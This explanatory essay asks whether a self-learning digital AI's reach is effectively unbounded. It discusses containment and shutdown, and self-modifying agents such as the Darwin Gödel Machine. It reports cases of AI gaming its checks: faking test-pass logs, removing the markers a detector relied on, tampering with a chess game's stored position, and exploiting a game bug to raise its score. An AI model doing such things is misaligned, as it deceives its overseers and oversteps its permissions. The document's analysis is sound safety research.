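# Is the reach of a self-learning AI in digital environments effectively unbounded?

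## The claim and the argument for it

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that a self-learning AI that acts only through computers and networks has no effective limit on what it can do. Their argument rests on a contrast with robots, whose bodies limit where they can be and what they can lift. Software has no body, and the rules it runs under are also software, which people rewrite every day and a capable program might rewrite too. If the claim is right, people who run such a system cannot rely on anything in its nature to limit its reach.

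Suppose a user asks a coding agent, an AI that writes and runs programs, to repair a fault in a billing program. The user gives it the folder that holds the program and an internet connection so that it can download the software libraries it needs. Suppose also that a warehouse robot has an arm and the task of moving parcels from a belt to a shelf. What could each of them come to affect?

The robot can affect only the parcels, the belt, the shelf and anyone who steps too close. Practice may make it quicker and gentler, but a parcel at the far end of the building stays out of reach until someone lays rails or buys a second robot. The coding agent starts with less, only a few hundred files. But the program sends out bills, so changing one line can change what customers pay. If other firms install the program, the agent's edits run on their machines as well. If the folder contains a password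 for the company's database, the agent may be able to use the database. The agent may also persuade a person, by message, to do what it cannot. None of these steps requires new hardware, but each depends on something else, such as an exposed password, a machine that responds or a person who agrees. Much of the dispute is over whether such things are ever scarce enough to stop a capable system.

### Terms

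An AI agent is a system that pursues a task through a series of actions, choosing each one based on the result of the last. A purely digital agent acts only by sending data, such as a command, an edit to a file, a request to a website or an email. Its digital environment is everything it can observe or change by exchanging data with computers, including files, programs, networks and online services. An embodied system, such as a warehouse robot, senses and acts through a physical body. Either kind is self-learning if it gains new behaviour from its own experience, or from data it generates, without a designer supplying each behaviour.

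Reach means the machines, data, people and physical processes that a system can affect, directly or through intermediaries. A permission is a right to use a particular file, machine or service, and often takes the form of a password or token. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that limits what a program inside it can read, change or contact; the user could put the coding agent in one that holds only the folder. Containment is a wider term that covers all measures that limit reach from outside, whatever the system's goals.

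Two further terms separate questions that the claim tends to conflate. A system's rule scope is the set of rules governing its actions that it can learn, choose or change. Some of these are stated rules, which nothing technical enforces, such as an instruction to leave the test files alone. Others are enforced rules, such as an operating system block on saving anything outside the folder. A system's capability scope is the set of outcomes it can bring about, given its skills, access and resources. A system can have a wide scope of one kind and a narrow scope of the other. An agent in a sealed sandbox might rewrite all its own instructions and affect nothing outside, while a trading program that cannot change any of its rules might still lose its owners a large sum of money.

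Neither phrase is standard vocabulary. The nearest published notion to capability scope is "control" as Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defines it: the set of actions that a system can execute under its current permissions, tools, physical access and institutional authorisations. In symbols, for a system *s* and the set *A* of all actions,

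C = {a ∈ A : a is permitted and executable by s}.

Luuk excludes skill from this set and counts it separately, as intelligence and knowledge. Capability scope includes both the set and skill, since two agents with the same database password may differ greatly in what they can do with it.

"Effectively unbounded" means that no limit would stop the AI before it could cause serious harm. This is a weaker claim than infinite reach, and its defenders need nothing stronger. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take the possibility of superintelligence seriously in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, but they still regard it as certain that such a system would not be omnipotent.

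### The five premises

Defenders seldom set the argument out step by step. Reconstructed, it runs as follows.

- Learning: the system gains skills that nobody gave it.
- Rules: digital rules are software, and the system can change software.
- Capability: digital skills combine with one another and cost little to copy.
- Physical: nothing like a robot's body limits the system.
- Containment: nobody can rely on barriers put up from outside.
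- Conclusion: the system's reach is effectively unbounded.

The argument works by elimination. Anything that stops a system from affecting something must be a gap in its skills, a rule, a shortage of resources, a physical obstacle or a barrier that someone has put in its way, and the premises are meant to rule out each of these.

Two well-known versions come from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, and from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Both assume an AI of at least human ability. The general claim covers any self-learning system without assuming that level of ability, so it depends more heavily on the Learning premise to explain how the system becomes skilled enough.

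A coding agent that tries a repair, runs the tests and keeps what worked already learns, on a small scale, behavior that no programmer wrote. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a later statement of Bengio's position, argues that a system trained on human writing need not level off at human ability, because developers train these systems on nearly everything people have written, and a system could therefore plan with a breadth of knowledge that no individual has. It could also write itself new tools, including search programs of the kind that let AlphaGo play the board game Go beyond human level.

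*How Rogue AIs may Arise* (Bengio, 2023) argues that a system has to find its own way to a goal that people set, and that in doing so it forms subgoals nobody chose. This is already a modest case of the Rules premise, because a subgoal governs what the system does next. The full premise extends to the rules of the environment. A robot can't change gravity however much it learns, but the rule that keeps an agent out of a folder is an entry in a computer's memory, and the right command alters it. Bengio's evidence on rules is about ChatGPT, which its makers trained and instructed to behave well and which users talked out of its restrictions within months. This is good evidence that stated rules are weak, but since it was people who got around them, it doesn't show that an AI can rewrite enforced rules.

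The usual source for Capability is Bengio, whose second hypothesis is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass human intelligence because the technology has advantages that brains lack. An AI on one computer can potentially copy itself onto an arbitrarily large number of others "to which it has access", and then pool what all its clones have learned. Engineers already do something similar when they spread the training of one large network over many machines. With enough memory and bandwidth, an AI can also read the whole internet, which nobody could do in a lifetime. Bengio writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that computers can exchange trillions of model parameters, the numbers that store what a network has learned, while people pass on a few bits per second through speech. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, similarly says in remarks quoted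 by Claremont McKenna College that thousands of identical agents can study thousands of different datasets and share the results.

The cost of running all these copies is falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. If that continued, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. They add that more advanced systems may need far more computing power, which would offset part of the saving. Bengio's qualification about access also matters, because copying multiplies a system only on machines it can already use, and getting onto other machines depends on permissions and therefore on containment.

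A World Economic Forum article (2015) makes an older, milder claim related to the Physical premise. It compares the simulated and physical leagues of RoboCup, a robot football competition, and concludes that AI inside computer networks can advance much faster than robots, which need better hardware as well as better software. That claim concerns speed, while Yudkowsky and Soares discuss reach in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online material for their book. They write that being on a computer connected to the internet "isn't much of a limitation", since an AI with that connection can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker could do from a desk. For anything else, it can pay, trick, blackmail or ask people to act for it, much as crime bosses have run their operations from prison. It could also take over robots. RAND, an American policy research institute,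 has raised the possibility that millions of them will be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares give small examples of people already acting on an AI's output. A language model drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI switched off ChatGPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter users, many of them demanded it back. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that neither system was trying to cause these reactions, and ask what a system that tried could do. Bengio similarly argues that a rogue AI "with no actual robotic body" could wreak havoc by learning from conversation how to sway people.

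The remaining barrier is containment. Its most drastic form is an air gap, which keeps the system off every network. In the FAQ, Bengio accepts that air gaps may have a place among other measures but doubts that any of these is a "silver bullet". Operators still have to converse with the system, which may influence them, and its code might leak or be stolen. Companies also make their money by connecting systems to as many customers as they can. He is no more hopeful about shutting the system down, because software is easy to copy and people who have come to depend on a system may resist its removal. Several of these reasons concern the people around the system more than its skill, so containment can fail because nobody is willing to pay for an air gap, even if the system could not defeat one.

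### What the conclusion needs

The argument depends on some premises more than others. It needs Capability, because an agent that meets no barriers still cannot do anything for which it lacks the skill or the resources. It also needs Physical, which has to cover more than its wording suggests. Having no body removes one physical limit, but the conclusion follows only if the agent is also not constrained by the others, including the supply of electricity, the time an experiment takes, and the need for people to do physical work.

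The remaining premises would lead to the same conclusion without Learning, since a company could in principle build a system with every dangerous skill already in it. But if the system can learn, its makers can no longer assume they know what it can do because they built in its skills.

Rules overlaps with Containment. An agent doesn't need to change a stated rule if it can ignore it. An enforced rule is a barrier, and if it runs on a machine the agent cannot alter, whether it will hold is a question for Containment. Rules is a separate issue only for limits the agent can alter, such as its goals, its instructions and the settings of the computer it runs on.

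The argument works by elimination, so it fails if even one kind of limit holds. If somebody builds a reliable barrier, for example, the Containment premise is false, and the other premises show only that the system's reach is unbounded unless it is contained. That conclusion is much weaker but not trivial, because it means that nothing about the system or its medium limits its reach. Any limit would depend entirely on the barrier and the people who maintain it.

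Even with all five premises in place, the wording of Containment needs care. If nobcan rely on the barriers, then the system's reach has no limit anyone can count on, but it does not follow that the system will get past them. For example, a lock that holds nine times in ten is unreliable, but it will usually keep a burglar out.

### Where the critics object

Much of the public argument about dangerous AI concerns questions other than reach. According to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, sceptics outside the industry mostly think superintelligence is too distant to worry about, while many people inside it accept that such systems will become powerful and argue over whether they can be given good goals. Critics who do address reach mainly dispute the Physical premise. The reviewer, for example, expects AI to progress fast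 but considers the step from intelligence to power over the physical world the weakest link in the book. He thinks living organisms, battles and elections are too complex for any intelligence to predict, so somebody has to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong. He adds that a rogue AI would start with far fewer material resources than governments and large companies. He notes that the physicists who made the atomic bomb possible needed a state to enrich the uranium, and that the power went to the politicians.

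Others object to how the word "intelligence" is used. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in Reason, argues that the same book treats understanding and acting as a single capacity. It gives the example of Google Maps, which can predict a commute but can't clear the traffic, and says that steering the world requires "feedback, memory, actuators, and persistent goals". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related distinction between capability and power in their essay on AI as a "normal technology" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), and they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations.

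Luuk tries to quantify the delay that experiments impose. In his simulation, an agent searches for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time, and only one in ten is useful. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical setting. An agent that always picked the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one. This gap comes mostly from the hundredfold difference that Luuk assumed, so the simulation illustrates the objection more than it tests it. It does show that better judgement about what to try next doesn't shorten each test. Luuk also concedes that experiments cause less delay where everything that matters is digital.

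Dependence on people is another physical limit. According to a post from AI Impacts, a research group, an AI that killed everyone would lose a power grid that people run and a supply of processors that wear out in roughly five to seven years and come from one of the most complicated supply chains. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, describes a similar finding in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and his colleagues concluded that to cause extinction, an AI would need to have that objective, control key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, be able to win human help and stay hidden, and have the means to keep operating once people were gone.

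Both objections are about extinction, which is a much higher bar than serious harm. Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, but he still calls that outcome cataclysmic.

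## What self-learning adds, and what limits it

According to the Learning premise, a self-learning system gains skills that nobody gave it. How far it gets depends on which parts of itself it changes and how it finds out whether a change helped.

### Three kinds of self-learning

Much self-learning happens in training, before release. The system tries something, and a training program adjusts its parameters to make whatever worked more likely. After release the parameters usually stay fixed, but an agent can still accumulate memory and skills by saving notes or short programs to reuse. An agent may also edit its own code, possibly including its learning procedure.

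*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts self-improvement methods by whether they change the foundation model or the scaffold around it. The foundation model is the large pretrained network at the core of a modern agent, and the scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools and control code. Updating the model is slower and harder to undo than updating the scaffold, but the gains are more stable and carry over to many tasks. Saved notes and self-written code are both part of the scaffold, so an agent can learn a good deal without changing the model's parameters.

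In 2026, trial and error is a normal part of training the leading language models, and many commercial assistants keep a memory between conversations. It is less clear how many deployed agents edit their own code. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped build a self-modifying agent, says in its blog post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that most AI systems learn only during training. Ren and colleagues see self-improving agents moving from prototypes to deployed systems, but they count changes to prompts and memory as self-improvement, so this does not imply that commercial products rewrite their own learning procedures. The two self-modifying agents described below are research systems.

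### Trial and error in training

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, learned Go from the rules alone, without records of human games. It learned by playing against itself in a five-step loop.

1. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with a forecast of who will win.
2. A search program uses the network to explore likely continuations. The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick by itself.
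3. The system plays both sides of a game, choosing its moves by search, until the rules of Go decide the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the results of the search and its forecasts closer to the results of the games.
5. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the loop starts again.

The system always has an opponent of its own strength and never has to wait for a person to supply another game. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperagents* that self-play took neural networks beyond human level in games such as Go and chess, but that the learning algorithms were designed by people and stayed fixed. AlphaGo Zero supports the Learning premise in one respect, because it gained skill that no teacher could have given it. But it learned only one game, whose rules its makers had supplied (DeepMind's later MuZero had to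 learn the rules too), and nothing in its training led it to learn anything else.

Developers now use a related method on language models. The model attempts many programming or mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. These tasks are far more varied than Go, but people still choose them. The learning also normally stops when developers release the model.

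### Memory and stored skills

An agent can improve without any change to its parameters by keeping notes. After each attempt at a task, it compares the result with earlier ones and records what seems to have made the difference. It then reads its notes before the next attempt.

The agents in the Hyperagents experiments did this with a memory tool they had written without being instructed to. One of their tasks was to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. According to one agent's notes from January 2026, version 55 was right about 63% of the papers but was too harsh, accepting only a quarter of them. Version 64 was right about 61% and accepted about half. The agent proposed combining the two. A later edit overcorrected, and version 66 accepted 94% of the papers while its accuracy fell to 52%. The agent saved this result too, traced it to phrases in its prompt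 such as "critical yet fair", and wrote a new prompt with explicit grounds for rejection.

In another task, the agents came closer to storing a skill. They had to write reward functions, which are formulas that score a simulated robot's movements while it learns to walk. Early attempts often failed because they referred to variables that did not exist. The agents gradually built a reference list of valid variables and workable settings, and the failures stopped.

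Both examples come from a research experiment in which the system went through many versions of itself, but an agent working for a customer could keep notes in the same way. The notes are as easy to copy as any other software, but their usefulness is limited by the ability of the model that reads them, and they can be wrong.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The idea of a program that improves its own code is much older than language models. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will be beneficial. In practice, such proofs are infeasible. Even a simple change, such as giving a coding agent another tool, may improve performance with one model and worsen it with another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces proof with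 testing.

The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with frozen parameters and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It keeps an archive of every working agent it produces. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes one new feature and edits its own code to add it. The new agent then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Even weak agents can be picked, because a change that lowers the score may lead to a better one later, as happened twice in the ancestry of the best agent.

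After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The best agents could view a file by line instead of all at once. They also made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose among them. Two comparisons suggest that the design mattered. When the original agent made all the changes, so that improvements did not feed into later rounds, progress soon tapered off. Without the archive, one bad edit held back everything after it.

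The gains also carried over to other models, though unevenly. The evolved code raised the SWE-bench score from 23% to 33% with o3-mini, and from 19% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The self-written code was the same in both cases, so its value depended heavily on the model, which other people had trained and the agent could not change. Zhang and colleagues accept that the model's abilities limit what their system can achieve.

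The experiment had other limits. The agents ran in sandboxes with time limits and little network access. They could edit their own Python code but not the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. People monitored the changes, and nobody used the resulting agents for real software work. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine also left unchanged the procedure that turns test logs into an instruction for the next change. Its developers had written that procedure for coding. The design also relied on the fact that an agent that gets better at coding gets better at editing its own code. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not help an agent do that.

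Hyperagents, a later system from some of the same researchers, removes both restrictions. It combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which makes the changes, in a single program. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including its own code, so the system can change how it improves as well as what it does.

Zhang and colleagues ran each version of the experiment five times and report the median. On Polyglot, the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of the earlier system. In paper review, accuracy on papers new to the agents rose from zero to 71%, compared with 63% for a human-designed AI reviewer. On a robot task, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard reward function.

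The initial score of zero in paper review exaggerates the gain, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format and part of what the system learned was how to format them. The researchers also compared the system with a Darwin Gödel Machine whose instructions they had rewritten by hand for the new tasks. That version reached 59% and 0.348, and the differences were not statistically significant. The editable procedure seems to have done about as well as engineers tailoring the system by hand, which saves their labour but does not show that it can outdo them.

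A second experiment tested whether the agents had learned anything general about self-improvement. The researchers transferred agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With the meta agent held fixed for 50 rounds, the transferred agents produced graders that scored 63%, compared with zero for the original agent's graders. Transferring only the meta agent gave nearly the full benefit (62%), while transferring only the task agent gave little (10%).

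This is good evidence that an improvement procedure developed in one field can be useful in another. But the original agent's score of zero again reflected a problem with the output format. When the researchers let the meta agent keep changing and extended the run to 200 rounds, agents that started from scratch reached 61% and the transferred ones reached 64%, a difference that was also not significant. Transfer seems to have sped up early improvement more than it raised the level agents could eventually reach.

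The system could not edit the scoring, the tasks, the language model or the number of rounds. It ran in sandboxed containers without general internet access and with limits on time, memory and computing. In most experiments the rule for choosing parents was also fixed. When the system could edit this rule, its version did somewhat better than random choice and somewhat worse than the researchers' rule, but neither difference was significant.

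Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be the reason, and they say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The researchers imposed these restrictions themselves, partly for safety, and a defender of the Learning premise can rightly reply that others might lift them. But it is still unclear what the system would learn from if nobody supplied the tasks and scores.

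### The need for a signal of success

A self-modifying system learns only if it keeps the changes that help and drops the ones that don't, so it needs some signal of which changes help. AlphaGo Zero got its signal from the rules of Go, and the Darwin Gödel Machine got it from software tests. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, had no adequate signal of its own. Ren and colleagues, citing Schmidhuber, attribute much of its success to its user, who interpreted the output and discarded unproductive rules.

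The signal also has to take little time and effort to produce, because a learner needs so many verdicts. If each of the 80 agents in a Darwin Gödel Machine run attempts 60 tasks, the system needs 4,800 verdicts. Software tests can supply that many without human help, but a person who spent ten minutes on each would need 800 hours. Self-learning therefore works best on tasks that a computer can check, such as code that has to pass tests, proofs in a formal language and games. A business plan or a diplomatic negotiation produces only one result, which comes late and has many other causes. Robots that learn by physical practice also have to wait for each movement to finish, which is one reason the Hyperagents experiments used a simulated robot.

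When a task has no objective answer, developers can use human judgement instead, but the system then learns to match that judgement. The AI paper reviewers in Hyperagents learned to predict conference decisions, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not measure the quality of the reviews.

Even a checkable signal can mislead if the system can interfere with it. Sakana AI reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes produced a log falsely indicating that it had run its software tests and passed. The agent later read the log as part of its own record and proceeded as if its changes worked. The researchers then gave it the goal of reducing such fabrications, which they detected with special markers in the output. Some versions solved the problem, but others removed the markers, although the instructions forbade it, and got a perfect score because the detector relied on those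 markers. The researchers noticed this because the archive records every change.

A system that corrupts its own training signal stops learning the skill its makers intended, which limits how far it can improve without supervision. But it has also learned to get around a stated rule, which is concerning. The need for a checkable signal does not keep dangerous skills out of reach either. For example, a computer can check whether a program has gained access to another machine.

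The Learning premise is therefore best supported for skills with quick, reliable feedback. For persuasion or long-term strategy, a system must rely mainly on what it learned from human writing, or practise on people and wait for the results.

### A limit from learning theory

A system with a good signal and complete freedom to change itself can still go wrong by becoming too flexible for the data it has. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves a theorem about when this happens.

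The theorem depends on a measure of flexibility called capacity. Suppose an agent that flags suspicious payments can at first only use rules of the form "flag everything above a certain amount". For any single payment, one such rule flags it and another lets it through. But with payments of 10 and 50, no rule flags the 10 and passes the 50. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, of a family of rules is the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers, so the VC dimension of this family is 1.

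Now suppose the agent changes itself so that it can flag the payments in any single range, such as 20 to 30. For two payments it can produce all four patterns, but for three it cannot flag the smallest and the largest while passing the one between them, so the VC dimension is 2. With *k* separate ranges it is 2*k*. If the agent adds a range every time this improves its fit to past payments, it can eventually put a tiny range around each fraudulent one. It then scores perfectly on past payments but may have learned nothing that helps it detect new fraud.

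For a family with VC dimension *K*, learning theory offers a guarantee that holds whatever the pattern in the data. If the agent picks the rule that best fits *m* independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error on new cases exceeds that of the best rule in the family by at most about

√((K + log(1/δ)) / m).

This leaves out constants and slowly growing factors, so it shows how the number of examples needed grows but not the exact number. With δ at 0.05, log(1/δ) is about 3, so keeping the excess error to 0.1 takes roughly 100 × (*K* + 3) examples. The last column of the table shows what happens to an agent that has 10,300 examples and keeps adding ranges.

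| Ranges | Capacity *K* | Examples needed for an excess error of 0.1 | Excess error with 10,300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1,300 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 100 | 10,300 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 100,300 | 0.31 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,300 | 0.99 |

Error ranges from 0 to 1, so a guarantee that the excess error is at most 0.99 is worthless. Keeping the same guarantee with ten times the capacity takes roughly ten times as much data.

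Wang and colleagues extend this reasoning to agents that choose their own family of rules. Their theorem states that a guarantee of this kind survives self-modification if and only if

sup VC(H) < ∞,

where *H* ranges over every family that the agent could reach by changes its own decision procedure would accept. The expression means that a single finite number must cap the capacity of them all. It is not enough for each family to have a finite capacity. The payment agent always has a finite number of ranges, but if it can keep adding more, no amount of data will suffice for every version it might become.

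The result applies whether an agent alters its network's structure, its set of possible rules, or the way it selects changes. In each case, the guarantee depends on the capacity of the families the agent can reach. If that capacity is infinite, a better training algorithm doesn't help. Moving to another general-purpose computer doesn't affect the guarantee, though it may change the speed.

To stay within the limit, Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept a change only if it passes two tests. One checks that the new version makes fewer errors on validation data, a set of examples that the agent did not use for training. In symbols,

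error(new) ≤ error(old) − (2ε + τ),

where ε is the most by which either measured error is likely to be wrong and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. The 2ε is there because the old version may have looked worse than it is and the new one better. The other test checks that the new version belongs to a family whose capacity is at most *K*(*m*), a cap that depends on the amount of training data and that somebody must fix before looking at the validation data.

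With high probability, every change that passes both tests reduces the true error by at least τ, so the agent can't keep improving forever under a fixed cap. If its error starts at 0.30, the best rule under the cap has an error of 0.10, and τ is 0.02, it can accept at most ten changes. More data allows a higher cap. Wang and colleagues suggest raising it in proportion to the square root of *m*, so that four times the data permits twice the capacity. The excess error in the formula still shrinks, and the agent can continue to improve, but only as fast as new data comes in.

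### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee has to hold for every possible pattern in the data. An agent that loses it could do badly on some pattern, but the data it meets may be much easier to learn from. Modern neural networks are the standard example. They often have far more capacity than these formulas would justify for their training data, yet many still work well on new cases.

Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that a single oversized model may avoid the problem, but an agent that enlarges itself hundreds of times accumulates risk. In their experiment, an agent that let its capacity grow freely ended with a test loss (error on new data) of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for an agent that used the two tests. This result agrees with the theory, but the unrestricted agent did only somewhat worse and kept working. A small numerical experiment also can't show how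 a large language-model agent would behave.

The theorem's condition is also easier to meet than it looks. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so an agent confined to it has finite capacity. But with one gigabyte of memory, that capacity could be as high as eight billion, and by the formula above the agent would then need about 800 billion examples. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless in practice. The theorem leaves open the important question for real systems, which is whether capacity grows faster than useful data.

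Some of the theorem's assumptions fit poorly with an agent working on a network. The examples must be independent and come from a source that does not change, but a coding agent that edits a billing program changes the data it will see next. The theorem also concerns prediction errors, which are not the same as reach. An agent that passes both tests at every step may become reliably good at something harmful. An agent that learns nothing more may still have reach because it already holds the password to a database.

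Losing the guarantee could even make a system harder to control. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theorem to developers' corrections, such as training on human feedback, which are also learning signals and are in limited supply. If an agent's capacity grows without restriction, a correction that works on tested cases may no longer work on new ones. Corrections may still work without a guarantee, but developers who rely on them would have to keep checking after each round of self-modification.

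## Rule scope: which rules a system can learn or change

The Rules premise is that digital rules are software and that the system can change software. Whether this is true depends on the rule and on what the system does with it. A system learns a rule when it can predict what the rule allows. It breaks a rule when it violates the rule but leaves it in place. It rewrites a rule when it replaces the rule with a different one that applies from then on.

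### Four kinds of rule

Suppose a language-model agent plays chess against a program on the same computer. Mathematics applies to the game whatever anyone does. For example, a king and a knight can never checkmate a lone king, because no such position exists. The chess program also enforces some rules by rejecting illegal moves. The agent's prompt may contain a rule, such as an instruction to win fairly. The agent may also adopt its own rules, such as a note to castle early.

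| Kind of rule | Example | Can the agent learn it? | Can it break it? | Can it rewrite it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and mathematics | A king and a knight cannot checkmate a lone king | Yes | No | No |
| Enforced | The program rejects illegal moves | Yes | Only through an error in the program | Only if it can write where the rule is kept |
| Stated | "Win fairly" | Yes, by reading it | Yes | Only if it can edit the text |
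| Adopted | Castle early | It already has it | Yes | Yes, if the rule is in its notes |

An agent that edits the board to give itself an extra queen is playing from a different position. The fact about the king and the knight is still true, and the same mathematics applies to the new position. Encryption also relies on mathematics, so an agent that can copy an encrypted file may still be unable to read it.

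A system cannot always change even its own rules. The paper-reviewing agents in the Hyperagents experiments could rewrite their prompts whenever they inferred a better one from their notes. But a tendency that comes from training is stored in the model's parameters, which are often on a developer's servers where the agent cannot edit them.

### Learning the rules of chess

AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its developers gave it the rules, which its search used to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, whose search did not have the rules.

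MuZero uses a learned model with three parts. The first turns the board into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward. The third predicts, from any hidden state, which moves are promising and who will win. MuZero looks ahead by applying the model repeatedly, and training adjusts all three parts together, much as it adjusted AlphaGo Zero's network. The hidden state does not have to resemble a chessboard. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

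MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, its learned model stayed reliable even when it searched for ten seconds per move, after training with searches of about a tenth of a second. Extra search helped much less on Atari video games, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

The rules that MuZero learned were a model of the game, and changing the model did not change the game. If the model had been wrong about how bishops move, MuZero would have planned badly, but the bishops would have moved as before. The environment also supplied the legal moves for the current position, so MuZero could not play an illegal one. Although AlphaZero and MuZero both played chess better than any person, neither could change the rules of the game.

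### Changing the game from outside

An agent that can run commands on the computer hosting the game has more options than MuZero had. The position is stored in a file, and if the agent has permission to write to that file, it can change the position without making a move.

Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, tested whether language models would tamper with a game's software rather than lose. In February 2025, TIME reported that the researchers had told seven models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, and had run hundreds of trials with each. The models had almost no chance of winning by ordinary play.

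OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%, or about one in six of the trials in which it tried. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models did not try unless the researchers gave them hints. In a game that TIME describes, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". The safeguard failed because the agent could alter the stored position and the opposing program accepted the change.

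The researchers call these figures approximate because developers often adjust their models without telling users. They also think the study underestimates R1, which had less time to reason because its service was overloaded. OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini never tried to cheat, and the researchers suggest that the company may have tightened its safeguards. The attempt rates are therefore a poor measure of rule scope, since a model that never tampers with the game may still be capable of doing so.

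The change was also local. One game on one computer had a new position, while everybody else's chess stayed the same.

### When the laws of a world are a program

A robot at a wooden chessboard could also move a piece illegally, but it could not make the piece weightless. In a simulated world, even gravity is part of a program, so it is only as reliable as that program's code and security.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a 2018 case in which an AI learning to maximise its score in a video game found a series of seemingly random actions that made the score climb rapidly while the game stopped progressing. According to the paper, an error in the game's code had let the AI modify the score directly, although it could only press the buttons of a game controller and had no permission to edit files. Four years earlier, a computer-assisted human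 player had used an error in Super Mario World to jump to the end screen within minutes.

A narrow channel such as a controller therefore limits a system only if the program at the other end handles every input correctly. A system can also break a rule without understanding that it is doing so, because trial and error rewards a move that exploits a fault in the program just as it rewards a clever one. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that a learner with an impossibly high score is doing what its designers specified. Designers can, however, shut the system down whenever its score is implausibly high.

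Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, object to the Rules premise. They argue that robots and ordinary AI programs change their own rules only if some further set of rules permits it. Even when a program can alter some of its constraints, "what the algorithm is permitted to alter is not itself open to modification". The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this description, since its agents could edit their own code but not the procedure that selected parents.

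Beaulieu and Kriegman are right that there is always an outer set of rules. Strictly speaking, the video game fits this claim too, because the AI did only what the game's program allowed. But the program allowed more than its designers intended, so the outer rules may be much looser than the limits designers have in mind.

### Rules on other machines

Suppose the agent plays chess on a website. It can rearrange the pieces in its own copy of the game, but the website keeps another copy on its server and checks every move against that copy. To change the game on the server, the agent would need permission to write to the server or an error in the server's program that it could exploit.

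Records that other people hold set a similar limit. If the opponent and the tournament organiser each keep a list of the moves, an agent that alters one list creates a mismatch that anyone who compares the two can spot. The coding agent from the start of the report could change what a billing program charges, but a customer's copy of the contract would still show the agreed price. The agent might overcharge the customer for a while, which would be harmful, but it would not have changed what the customer owed.

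### A read-only file

A read-only file looks like a clear case of an enforced rule. Suppose the user marks the billing program's tests as read-only, so that the agent has to repair the program rather than change the tests to make it pass. The operating system will then block any attempt to save edits to the tests.

The mark is a setting, though, and the account that owns the file can normally remove it. An agent running under the user's account may have the same right, in which case the mark protects the file mainly against accidents. If the file belongs to an account that the agent cannot use, the agent needs new permissions or an error in the operating system to remove the mark.

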